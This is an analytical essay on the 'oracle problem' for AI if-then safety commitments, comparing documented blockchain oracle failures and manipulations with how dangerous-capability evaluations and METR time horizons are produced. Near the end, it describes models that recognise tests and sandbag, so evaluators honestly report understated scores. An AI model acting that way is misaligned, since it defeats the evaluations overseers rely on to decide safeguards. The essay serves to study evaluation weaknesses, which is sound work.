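# The oracle problem for safety commitments that depend on measured AI capability

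## Why a capability-based safety commitment needs an oracle

Many developers of advanced AI have promised to take certain precautions once a model can do certain dangerous things. For example, a rule might bar a developer from releasing a model that can give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon until stated safeguards are in place. Before anyone can follow this rule, someone has to report whether the model has that ability. Because the ability can't be read directly from the model, people have to test the model, interpret what it did and come to a decision. How well the promise protects the public depends on how well they do this.

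Programmers who write blockchain contracts met the same difficulty earlier. They use "oracle" to mean whoever or whatever reports a fact about the outside world to a contract or rule that acts on it. The oracle problem is that the rule cannot check this report, so it can execute perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

### Smart contracts and the oracle problem

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, each repeating the others' calculations so that nobody has to trust any one of them. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that automatically carries out an agreement once the agreement's conditions are met.

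Crop insurance is a convenient example, partly because it has been tried. In 2021 the insurance business ACRE Africa and several partners ran its weather cover for Kenyan smallholders on a smart-contract platform. The Center for Digital Future's *Smart Contract Climate Insurance in Kenya* reports that satellite weather data for each farmer's location triggered payouts by mobile phone, and that the average wait for a payout fell by 64%. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fellows spotlight on Kenya* (2021) describes a typical farmer with half an acre who pays about $5 a season and gets about $50 after a loss from bad weather, enough for seed and fertiliser. In the simplest version, the program compares a rainfall figure with an agreed level and pays if the figure is lower, without anyone visiting the field.

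The program has no access to the weather, though. Every computer on the network must get the same result from the same inputs, or the computers can't agree on what the shared ledger contains. *Oracles*, a guide for developers on the Ethereum blockchain, gives the example of a contract that looks up an exchange rate. Because the rate keeps changing, different computers would get different answers. A contract can therefore use only data already on the ledger, so an oracle has to put the rainfall figure there. The guide lists three criteria for judging an oracle: the data should come unaltered from the right source, it should be there when the contract needs it, and the people who supply it should have a reason to be honest. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a 2026 paper on AI oracles, puts the losses from oracle manipulation in 2022 at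 over $400 million.

Cryptography solves part of this problem. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, points out that a cryptographic proof can show that nobody altered the data in delivery, but not that the data was true in the first place. Sometimes that is enough. A digital signature on a degree certificate shows which university issued it, and readers already trust the university and see no motive for it to lie. When a company reports on a model it hopes to sell, a signature is less reassuring because readers can see a reason for it to misreport.

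### If-then commitments

The AI counterpart of the insurance clause is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, or work will be delayed until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The promise takes effect at a level of ability called the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire.

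His worked example, which is more exact than most, sets the threshold at the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance (perhaps more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person probably has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer may deploy a model with this ability only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

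Part of the attraction of if-then commitments is that people who disagree about the future can sign up to the same rule. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), argues that those who think dangerous abilities are far off should have no complaint, since if they are right the safeguards will never be required. This seems correct as far as it goes, but it moves the disagreement to the capability measurement, which both sides now have to accept.

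In Karnofsky's ideal experiment, determined novices with basic equipment and access to the model would try to make and release a biological weapon, and researchers would compare them with a control group that has no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use approximations. They can give people laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which is slow and expensive, or they can ask the model questions about biology, which was closer to the usual practice when Karnofsky wrote. The questions are meant to be strictly easier than advising a weapon-maker, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be able to give that advice. A good result proves much less, because many models might answer the questions and still be useless in a laboratory. The questions are therefore informative mainly while models fail them, and Painter was already warning in early 2025 that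 such arguments from inability were getting harder to make.

A developer can allow for error by setting the commitment to take effect some distance below the threshold. Karnofsky calls this safety margin a buffer. It helps, but he concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a given model has the ability in question.

Developers took up the idea quickly. At the time of the primer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer sets out its if-then commitments, and sixteen companies had said they would produce similar ones. Twelve companies published or updated a framework during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous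 behaviour. They differ on how often to test, how much safety margin to leave and what the developer must do. They typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation or nuclear power, and as of February 2026 there were no standardised external audits of whether companies followed their frameworks.

### Five links from behaviour to action

Five links connect what a model can do to what a developer does about it, and the insurance contract has the same five.

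| Link | Rainfall insurance | AI safety commitment | What can go wrong with the AI commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Rain falls on the field, or fails to | The model helps a novice with a weapon, or fails to | The model may behave differently under test than it does in use. |
| Test | A satellite or gauge takes readings | Evaluators set the model tasks that stand in for the real danger | The tasks may be poor stand-ins, or the evaluators may not draw out the model's full ability. |
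| Score | Millimetres over the season | The share of tasks the model completed, or the gain for people who used it | The number may be noisy, or the developer may pick the most convenient of several. |
| Determination | The season counts as a drought | Someone formally decides whether the model has reached the threshold | The people who decide may have a stake in the answer, or vague wording may allow either one. |
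| Action | The insurer pays | The safeguards go in, or the release waits | The developer may delay the safeguards, weaken them or rewrite the commitment. |

The score and the determination should be treated as separate steps, because accurate data can still lead to a wrong determination. This happened after a drought in Malawi. According to African Risk Capacity (2016), an agency of the African Union, the government had bought a policy for the 2015/16 season from the agency's insurance arm. The policy at first paid nothing, because the insurer's model estimated that the drought had affected few people, while the government's estimate was much higher. Investigators found that the satellite rainfall data agreed with measurements on the ground, but that the model wrongly assumed farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature. Many had switched to a 90-day variety, and the rain that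 year came at especially bad times for the shorter crop. After the insurer corrected the assumption, the policy paid about $8.1 million.

Every reading was accurate, but the conclusion was still badly wrong. A capability evaluation can easily lead to the same mistake. An evaluator may correctly record that a model answered 60% of a set of virology questions, but misjudge what that score implies about a novice in a laboratory.

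The AI case is harder in two ways. A gauge doesn't change how much rain falls, but Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. Anyone can also set up a second rain gauge, whereas the developer controls who can test a model before its release.

### What the parties can see and what a court can check

Economists who study contracts distinguish observable facts from verifiable ones. A fact is observable if the parties to an agreement can both see it. It is verifiable if they can also prove it to a third party with the power to enforce the agreement, usually a court. Much of the work of Oliver Hart and John Moore concerns agreements where the relevant facts are observable but not verifiable, so the contract cannot depend on them even though both sides know what happened.

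Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives the example of a power station built next to a coal mine. The station's operators want pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and nobody can say in advance which will matter. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. The mine may be within its rights to deliver ashy coal, and the station has no other supplier. People who draft safety frameworks face a similar problem when they try to define "serious help" with a weapon for models that do not exist yet.

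Even a well-drafted term needs somebody to apply it. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, asks why societies reward inventors with patents, which create monopolies, when a cash prize would spread the invention more cheaply. Part of his answer is that we do not trust a judge to decide what an invention was worth. The judge might be incompetent, have little incentive to become informed, or collude with one of the sides. The same worries apply to whoever decides what a model can do.

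Tirole also calculates how much such a weakness can limit the reward a buyer can credibly promise. Suppose a researcher may produce an innovation worth *V* to a buyer, who promises a reward *y* for it. If a court can verify that the innovation has arrived, the parties can set *y* as they like. But if they cannot describe the innovation in advance and can renegotiate afterwards, the buyer can reject a useful innovation as though it were worthless and then bargain for it afresh. If bargaining splits the gains equally, the buyer gets it for *V*/2, so a promise to pay more than that is not credible. The buyer gains by acting as if the event that triggers the payment never happened, and the contract provides no way to show otherwise. A developer that owes expensive safeguards only if its model is dangerous has the same incentive to act as if it is not.

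The developer is in a stronger position than the buyer in Tirole's example, where both parties know whether the innovation is any good. With an unreleased model, the developer may know a great deal about the ability and the public almost nothing, so the ability is often not even observable in the economists' sense.

Eric Maskin and Tirole proposed a remedy, which Hart explains with the same coal mine. The mine announces its cost of production, and the power station can accept the figure or challenge it by naming a lower one. After a challenge, the mine pays a large fine to a third party and is then offered the chance to supply coal at a price halfway between the two figures. If the mine accepts, it must have lied, since it would lose money on the sale at its announced cost, and the station collects the fine. If the mine refuses, the station pays a fine for a false challenge. When both parties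 are fully rational, the mine does best by announcing its true cost, and the court never has to measure anything. Hart knows of no case where this scheme has been used. A further problem for AI is that the challenger must already know the truth, and Hart cites work showing that the scheme is fragile when the parties' shared knowledge is even slightly imperfect.

Two more practical remedies remain. One is to make the promise depend on something a court can verify. Hart describes venture capital contracts that hand control of a start-up to its investors if earnings or net worth fall below a set figure. The figure is a crude guide to how well the founders are doing, but an accountant can check it. A developer could likewise tie its safeguards to a score on a named test, as a few have done. In the comparison by Bengio and colleagues, xAI and the coding company Magic set thresholds by benchmark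 scores. But the score can diverge from the danger it stands for, as the rainfall model did in Malawi. A threshold described in words stays closer to the danger but leaves more room for dispute.

The other remedy is to settle who decides whether the threshold has been met. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) explains, in its account of Hart's prize-winning research, that a careful allocation of decision rights can partly substitute for contracts that reward performance when those are hard to write or enforce. On this view, the choice of who decides may matter as much as the wording of the threshold.

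### Three kinds of trigger

In AI safety, the clearest existing trigger is a company's own policy. The company sets the threshold, usually runs or commissions the tests, decides whether the threshold has been met, and carries out the required action. Publicity adds some outside pressure, and some frameworks involve the board or provide for audits. But a company can revise its own policy. Karnofsky wants companies to adopt these commitments, but he does not expect voluntary ones to stop them from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He even suggests an escape clause in case a less careful competitor is about to pull ahead.

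A contract or a law lets someone other than the developer enforce a safety commitment, but this outside enforcement is only partly in place. Karnofsky hoped that regulators could build on tested if-then commitments within about two years of his primer. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite the European Union's AI Act, with a code of practice that covers evaluation and risk mitigation for the most advanced models, a California law (SB 53) on safety framework transparency and incident reporting, and a South Korean act on high-impact systems. As they describe them, these laws mostly require companies to assess, document and disclose. They don't go as far as a statute that names a capability and specifies what must happen when a model reaches it.

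Software could also execute the commitment with no further human decision, as in the Kenyan insurance. A program could, for example, block a release or pay out a deposit when a score crosses a threshold. None of the frameworks in Bengio and colleagues' comparison describes such a mechanism, and for AI safety it is best treated as a proposal. It would stop a developer from explaining away an inconvenient result, but it would also have left Malawi with no payout. The $8.1 million came only after people noticed that the result looked wrong, asked farmers what they had planted, and amended the policy.

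## How blockchain oracles fail and how they are defended

Smart contracts that lend and trade digital assets have acted on oracle reports for years, sometimes with more than $100 million at stake, and their failures are publicly documented in detail. Most of the cases below involve lending. A borrower deposits one asset with the contract as collateral and borrows another, up to some share of the collateral's value. An oracle supplies the price used to calculate that value. The lenders usually know nothing about the borrower and rely on the collateral to cover the debt, so they can lose money if the price is wrong.

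If the reported price of collateral is too high, a borrower can borrow more than the collateral is worth and never repay. If it is too low, the contract sells the collateral of borrowers who had posted enough. Similarly, if a report understates a model's capability, a developer may release a dangerous model without safeguards, and if it overstates the capability, the developer pays for safeguards the model did not need.

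### An accurate report of a manipulated price

On 11 October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg took about $114 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, which was almost everything the platform had available to lend. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, describes the steps in its civil suit, *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023).

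Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts and put $5 million into each. He used one to bet about $19 million that MNGO, the platform's own token, would rise, and the other to take the opposite side of that bet. A gain in one account was a loss in the other, but the losing account could lose only its $5 million deposit, while Mango would count the winning account's paper profit as collateral for a loan.

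Mango's oracle averaged the price of MNGO on three outside exchanges. In less than half an hour, Eisenberg bought large amounts of the token on all three. On one, where about 120,000 tokens normally traded in an hour, he bought about a million for a little over $75,000, raising the price from $0.04 to $0.45. On the other two, the price reached $0.13 and $0.91. The price on Mango rose to $0.54, which lifted the winning bet from about $19 million to over $200 million. Eisenberg borrowed against it, moved the borrowed assets off the platform and stopped buying. MNGO soon fell to about $0.02.

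The oracle worked correctly, in that it reported prices somebody had actually paid. Taking the median of the three exchanges, a common safeguard, would have given about $0.45, still eleven times the normal price. The problem was that the market for MNGO was so small that one person could move every source at once, while the sum that depended on the price was far larger by comparison.

Mango's token holders, who governed the platform, then voted to let Eisenberg keep $47 million as a reward for finding the flaw if he returned about $67 million. The platform's published limit for such rewards was $1 million. He returned the money, and Mango added $25 million from its treasury to compensate users.

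Eisenberg maintained that he had traded legally and used the platform as designed. In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. In 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the first two convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains the judge's reasoning that the platform, not Eisenberg, had measured the collateral, so he had not represented anything untrue. Mango also had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that pressing a button marked "borrow" created a duty to repay. Prosecutors appealed, and their brief of 22 December 2025 cites a user guide that told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

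The judge's reasoning is a concern for any commitment based on a measured figure. If the agreement refers only to the number, someone who manipulates the number may not have lied to anyone. A developer that promised safeguards above a certain test score could make a similar argument if it found a way to keep the score low.

### A wrong value passed on

Synthetix, a platform on Ethereum, lets people trade tokens that track the prices of outside assets. In June 2019, one of the commercial services that supplied its exchange rates began intermittently reporting a price for the Korean won that was 1,000 times too high. Synthetix's oracle could discard outliers, but an earlier outage had left only two services supplying the won price, and nobody had noticed. By its own account, Synthetix then published the average of their two prices.

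The average of a correct price and one that is 1,000 times too high is about 500 times too high. An automated trading program detected the error and traded in and out of the won token, making over $1 billion in paper profit in less than an hour. The real loss would have been far smaller, because nobody could have sold that many tokens at the quoted price. The Block's *Synthetix suffers oracle attack, more than 37 million synthetic ether exposed* reports the amount taken in tokens and describes the dollar value as hard to calculate for this reason. After users reported the problem, the chief technology officer switched off the oracle, which halted all trading. The program's owner agreed to reverse the trades for a reward.

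The outlier check needed at least three sources, so that a wrong one would stand out from the others. With only two, the median equals the average, and the program could not identify which source was wrong. Synthetix did not realize for some time that the safeguard had stopped working.

A more recent case began with a safeguard at Aave, one of the largest lending platforms. Aave accepts as collateral a token called wstETH, which represents ether that its owner has locked up to earn rewards. Each wstETH converts into a slowly growing amount of a companion token, stETH, so Aave caps the conversion rate it will accept. According to Live Bitcoin News' *aave fixes steth oracle bug that triggered 700k in liquidations*, the cap exists to stop attackers from inflating the price.

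On 10 March 2026 a newly deployed automated agent updated the cap and set it too low. The *Post-Mortem* by LlamaRisk, one of Aave's risk advisers, puts the resulting price error at about 2.85%. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) traces the mistake to a mismatch between a stored exchange rate and its recorded time. This small error was enough to trigger liquidations because the affected borrowers were using a mode that lets them borrow close to the full value of their collateral. The contracts sold about 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26 million, from 34 accounts.

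No lender lost money. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* reports that the traders who bought the collateral at a discount gained about 499 ether, of which Aave recovered roughly 154. Aave's service providers promised to compensate the borrowers, and Chaos Labs, which operated the oracle, accepted responsibility for the update. The borrowers had left themselves almost no margin, so an error of under 3% was enough to trigger the sale of their collateral. A safety margin below a capability threshold similarly protects against measurement error, provided that it is wider than the likely error.

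Machine learning might help catch bad values like these before a contract acts on them. Caldarelli considers it useful for detecting anomalies and choosing between sources, but argues that it only filters inputs, which remain unverifiable, and that it adds errors of its own.

### A feed that froze

In May 2022 LUNA, the token of the Terra blockchain, lost nearly all its value within days. Venus, a lending platform that accepted LUNA as collateral, got the token's price from Chainlink, a major supplier of oracle data. At about 09:20 UTC on 12 May the LUNA feed reached a minimum price, and Chainlink suspended it at $0.107. Venus reports that its LUNA market stayed open while the real price kept falling.

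By the time Venus paused lending, LUNA was trading at about $0.01. Two accounts had deposited 230 million LUNA, which the platform valued at more than $24 million, and had borrowed about $13.5 million against it. At the market price, the deposit was worth $2.3 million, about $11 million less than the loans. That matches the loss in the headline of The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt* reports that Blizz Finance, a smaller lender, lost about $8.3 million, everything it held, and had no reserve from which to repay anyone.

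Chainlink had a reasonable case for suspending a feed in such extreme conditions. The damage came when the lenders' programs treated the last price as the current one. A contract can avoid this by checking how old a price is and blocking loans once it passes some limit. It can also compare sources. According to the security firm OpenZeppelin, Venus's current design collects prices from several oracles and tests whether they look trustworthy before using one.

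### A disputed vote

When a contract depends on an event rather than a market price, somebody has to judge whether the event happened. In early 2025, Polymarket, a site where people bet on anything from elections to AI rankings, ran a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Traders staked about $7 million. The market settled as "yes" in late March, although the two governments had not concluded a deal and did not sign one until 30 April.

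Polymarket leaves such rulings to an oracle service called UMA. Anyone can propose an answer and back it with a deposit. If a dispute over the answer reaches the final stage, holders of UMA's token vote on it, with votes weighted by the number of tokens. Traders who studied the minerals vote said that one holder had cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the total. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own guidance on the market, but gave no refunds because it did not consider this a market failure.

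A quarter is not a majority, so many others must have voted "yes" as well. It is unclear whether the large holder acted in bad faith. But UMA fines people who vote with the losing side, which gives small holders a reason to vote as they expect the large ones to, whatever actually happened. The fine is meant to discourage careless and dishonest voting, but UMA can't base it directly on accuracy because the vote is its only way to determine the right answer.

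### Medians and deposits

The usual defence against a bad reporter is to have many reporters and take the median. Suppose 21 reporters each submit a price. The median is the eleventh price from the bottom. If ten reporters lie by submitting very high prices, the eleventh is still the highest honest price, so the liars can shift the result only within the honest range. If eleven reporters lie, they can set the median to whatever they like. The mean is a much weaker defence because a single liar can move it any distance.

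Many designs also require each reporter to lock up a deposit, called a stake, and forfeit it for a false report. Pasdar, Dong and Lee (2021), in *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns*, state the principle that corrupting the network should cost more than an attacker could gain by it. If each of the 21 reporters stakes $2 million, an attacker has to compensate eleven of them for a total of $22 million in lost stakes. A contract that holds $100 million is therefore not safe, since the attacker would make a $78 million profit.

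To protect that contract with 21 reporters, each would have to stake more than $9 million. With stakes of $2 million, it would take 101 reporters, because an attacker would then need 51 of them at a cost of $102 million. Even these figures are optimistic, because many contracts may read the same price and an attacker can profit from all of them at once. The cost of an attack must therefore exceed the total gain across every contract that uses the feed. That cost also falls if false reports sometimes go unpunished. If the system catches only half of them, eleven liars who each staked $2 million can expect to lose $11 million in total.

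In a scheme known as the P + epsilon attack, a briber may not have to pay anything. Suppose the system fines any reporter who disagrees with the majority its full $2 million stake. The briber promises each reporter slightly more than $2 million, but only if it gives the false answer and the false answer loses. A reporter who lies and ends up in the minority then comes out slightly ahead, whereas an honest reporter would only have kept its stake. If the false answer wins, the liars keep their stakes and the honest reporters lose theirs. Lying pays better either way, so every reporter lies, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing. The briber does need to show that it could pay, but a little over $20 million is enough, because the false answer can lose only if ten or fewer reporters accept the offer.

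All of this assumes that the reporters are separate people. Caldarelli notes that anonymous reporters may be a single person with many accounts, and that reporters with competing interests can collude. Some early systems tried to measure a reporter's reputation in tokens, but people can sell tokens, and thieves have stolen them. An attacker can also bypass the reporters. Eisenberg moved the market they were reporting on instead of bribing them, because it was cheaper. The true cost of corruption is therefore the cost of the cheapest way to produce a false result. Authenticated data feeds prove where a figure came from, but they don't prevent this kind of market manipulation.

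### Averages over time

A contract can make brief price manipulation more expensive by using an average of recent prices instead of the latest one. A blockchain adds transactions to its ledger in batches called blocks. A typical design records a price for each block and averages the prices over a fixed number of blocks.

Take a window of 30 blocks and a normal price of 1. An attacker who wants to double the average by distorting a single block has to push the price in that block to *x*, where

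(29 × 1 + *x*) / 30 = 2

so *x* is 31. The attacker must buy enough to drive the price to 31 times its normal level, and then hopes to sell again before other traders take advantage of it. Averaging the logarithms of the prices, which gives their geometric mean, is stricter still. The price in that one block would have to reach 2³⁰, or about a billion, times the normal level.

The protection weakens quickly if the attacker can hold the price up for longer. To double the ordinary average over 30 blocks, an attacker who holds the price up for *k* of them must raise it to 1 + 30/*k* times normal. That is 7 times normal for five blocks, 4 times for ten, and twice for all thirty. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so thirty blocks take six minutes. Eisenberg kept buying on one exchange for about twenty minutes, so a window that short would probably not have protected Mango.

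A longer averaging window makes the price harder to manipulate but slower to reflect real changes. Caldarelli points out that averaging in general filters out genuine spikes along with false ones. If LUNA had fallen steadily from $0.107 to $0.01 over the window, the average at the end would have been almost $0.06, almost six times the market price. Borrowers could then have exploited Venus much as they did with the frozen feed.

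### Claims that stand unless someone objects

Optimistic oracles, such as UMA, accept a claim unless somebody challenges it within a set time. The person making the claim posts a bond, a challenger posts another, and whoever loses the dispute forfeits their bond. Most claims go unchallenged, so the system can settle many questions with little work.

A dispute system works only if somebody finds it worthwhile to check claims. Suppose each bond is $1,000, the winner of a dispute takes the loser's bond, and checking a claim costs $100. Even if challengers always win when they are right, checking is profitable only when more than one claim in ten is false. If false claims are rarer than that, nobody has a financial reason to check, and making a false claim becomes safe. Truebit, a service that runs large computations for Ethereum contracts, addresses this by paying challengers out of a jackpot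 fund, as Pasdar and colleagues describe.

Challengers must also expect to win. Someone who knows that a claim is false, but sees only a 50% chance that the voters will agree, can expect to gain nothing by risking $1,000 to win $1,000. If a few large holders dominate the vote, people who know the facts may have no financial reason to challenge a false claim.

Truebit settles disputes by recomputation instead of a vote. When a challenger disputes the result of a computation, the two sides compare their work at successive points until they find the single step where their results differ. The blockchain then runs that step to determine who was right. If each comparison halves the stretch in dispute, a computation of a billion steps needs only about 30 comparisons. This works because a blockchain can repeat any step of a calculation. UMA's process has to end with people's votes because a blockchain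 can't repeat an event such as a negotiation between Washington and Kyiv.

Anyone with the transcripts of an AI evaluation and a fixed marking scheme can recalculate the score, but whoever has the authority to decide will settle a dispute about the determination.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The comparison between the cost of corrupting an oracle and the gain from doing so also applies to AI evaluation, where the result is discouraging. Suppose an outside evaluator earns $2 million a year from testing a developer's models, and an unfavourable finding would cost the developer $500 million in delayed sales. No testing organisation could post a deposit large enough to match that. The developer would not even need to offer a bribe, because the evaluator knows that the developer decides whether to renew its contract. Staking money on honest reporting can help, but most of the protection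 has to come from elsewhere, such as legal liability or a funder other than the developer.

Mango and Synthetix both had fewer independent sources than it seemed. One trader moved the price on all three of Mango's exchanges, and Synthetix was down to two suppliers without knowing it. Three evaluators who use the same questions on a model version that the developer prepared are likewise closer to one source than to three. Venus's mistake of relying on an out-of-date price is also easy to repeat. A pre-release test result applies to the model with the tools and prompting methods of that time, and people often get more out of a model later. If a result expires and nobody has replaced it, the cautious default is to treat the threshold as reached, just as a lending contract should stop lending when its price is out of date.

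Recovery is much harder in the AI case, so AI developers can't rely on learning from failures to the same extent as blockchain platforms. Synthetix reversed its trades, Mango got more than half its money back, and Aave could work out what it owed to each of 34 accounts. In each case people could also stop the program once they saw that something was wrong. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that anyone could download, and no amount of money could make up for the harm from a released pathogen.

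The defences also depend on reporters being able to check the facts themselves. Anyone can see what MNGO trades for, so a new reporter can join and a suspicious outsider can challenge a false price. A developer controls access to its unreleased model, so an optimistic design works especially badly for claims about that model. If the developer declares that the model is below the threshold and nobody outside can test it, nobody will object, and the lack of objections will be indistinguishable from agreement.

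A price also has an agreed definition. People may argue over which exchanges to include or how long to average, but once they settle that, two honest reporters will get nearly the same number. A threshold worded as "serious help" is more like the question about the minerals deal than the price of a token, and it is harder to settle than the minerals question, which a signed agreement would have resolved.

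Taking the median may even be the wrong way to combine the reports. The true price of an asset probably lies somewhere in the middle of the reports, but a model's capability is closer to the maximum. If twenty teams fail to get a dangerous result out of a model and the twenty-first succeeds in a fair test, the model has the ability, and the median report is wrong. A rule that discards outliers would throw away the twenty-first team's result, which is the most important one. Somebody still has to examine that result, because it might be an error, for example if the answers had leaked into the training data.

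Finally, unlike a price, a model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does so with every evaluator, all 21 will honestly report the same low score. Their agreement would look like strong evidence, but the score would understate the model's capability, and requiring larger deposits from the evaluators would not correct it.

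## How a dangerous-capability score is produced and how far off it can be

Evaluators have to build their own measurement of how much a model would help someone make a weapon, because they can't look it up the way a price oracle looks up a token's last sale price. They start from a feared harm, choose tasks that stand in for it, try to get the model's best performance on those tasks, grade the results and compare them with a cut-off. Every step takes judgement, and a different choice at any step can change the final decision.

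### A trial with novices

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contains a fairly typical example of a dangerous-capability test. (A system card is a developer's description of a new model and the tests it ran.) Anthropic was concerned that a model might significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use a biological weapon. It couldn't let anyone try this, so it tested an earlier, safer stage, in which novices wrote a plan for acquiring such a weapon.

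Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days for the task. The control group could use only basic internet resources. Each of the other groups also had one of the two models, without its usual safeguards so that refusals would not hide its capabilities. Anthropic trained the participants to use the models well and gave them incentives to do so. The consulting firm Deloitte then graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

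| Group | Average score | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% (± 13 points) | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% (± 11 points) | 1.7 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% (± 13 points) | 2.5 times |

To set the cut-off, Anthropic roughly calculated that a fivefold improvement, or uplift, would mean significant additional risk, while an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was just under 2.8 times. Anthropic considered this too close to rule out the danger, and released the model with stricter safeguards.

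That decision seems right, because the ratio depends heavily on the control group. If the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus group would have given an uplift of about 3.2 times, which is over the lower cut-off. In a group of nine, a five-point change in the average is a change of only 45 points in total, so one participant doing badly over the two days could account for it. The control average also limits the ratio. At 25%, perfect plans from everyone in the Opus group would have given an uplift of four, so this trial could not have produced a fivefold result.

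The trial also assesses only written plans. Someone with an excellent plan may still fail in the laboratory, in which case the trial overstates the danger. But it may understate the danger because it lasts only two days, while a real attacker could spend months with the model and return to it whenever something went wrong.

### METR's time horizon

Some thresholds concern what a model can do by itself, such as carrying out AI research without supervision. METR's time horizon is a widely used score for these. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and estimated a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model. The model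 itself usually works for much less time than its horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR produces a time-horizon figure. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step, and adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. Next it runs the main test, with six attempts at each task and about a thousand attempts in all. Reviewers look for cases where the model passed by exploiting a loophole and correct the scores. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

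METR then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. To find the 80% horizon, set *p* to 0.8, which gives *t* = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). With *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, for instance, the 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours. A commitment that mentions a time horizon therefore has to say which one, since the two can differ by a factor of ten.

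The latest figures are much higher than 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures follow an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had to add much longer tasks because the old set was running out of tasks that were long enough. In May 2026 it had begun warning that any figure above 16 hours on the old set was unreliable.

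### How wide the error bars are

Capability estimates become less precise as a model nears the top of a test, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing tasks and attempts at random from its own results, refitting the curve each time and recording how much the estimate varies. The upper end is so high because the test had few long tasks for the model to fail. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes more than a year to go from 5.3 to 66 hours.

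The interval reflects which tasks happened to be in the set, but it leaves out the analyst's choices. METR (2026) reworked the figures under various other assumptions, with these results for Opus 4.6 or for recent models as a group:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out the tasks that are publicly available | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
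| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Fit a different but reasonable curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | The best models fall by perhaps 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

The 15-minute row is the strangest, since a model that never failed an easy task would be better than the real Opus 4.6 and yet get a lower score. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial, and the fitting procedure accommodates those failures by making the curve less steep. Removing them lets the curve drop more sharply and cross 50% at a shorter task length, which lowers the score.

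Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least eight hours. Opus 4.6 would have been well above that threshold when measured on all the tasks, but below it when measured on only the private tasks, which METR says would also have been a reasonable choice. Such a commitment therefore needs to specify the task set, the method of analysis and the threshold in advance.

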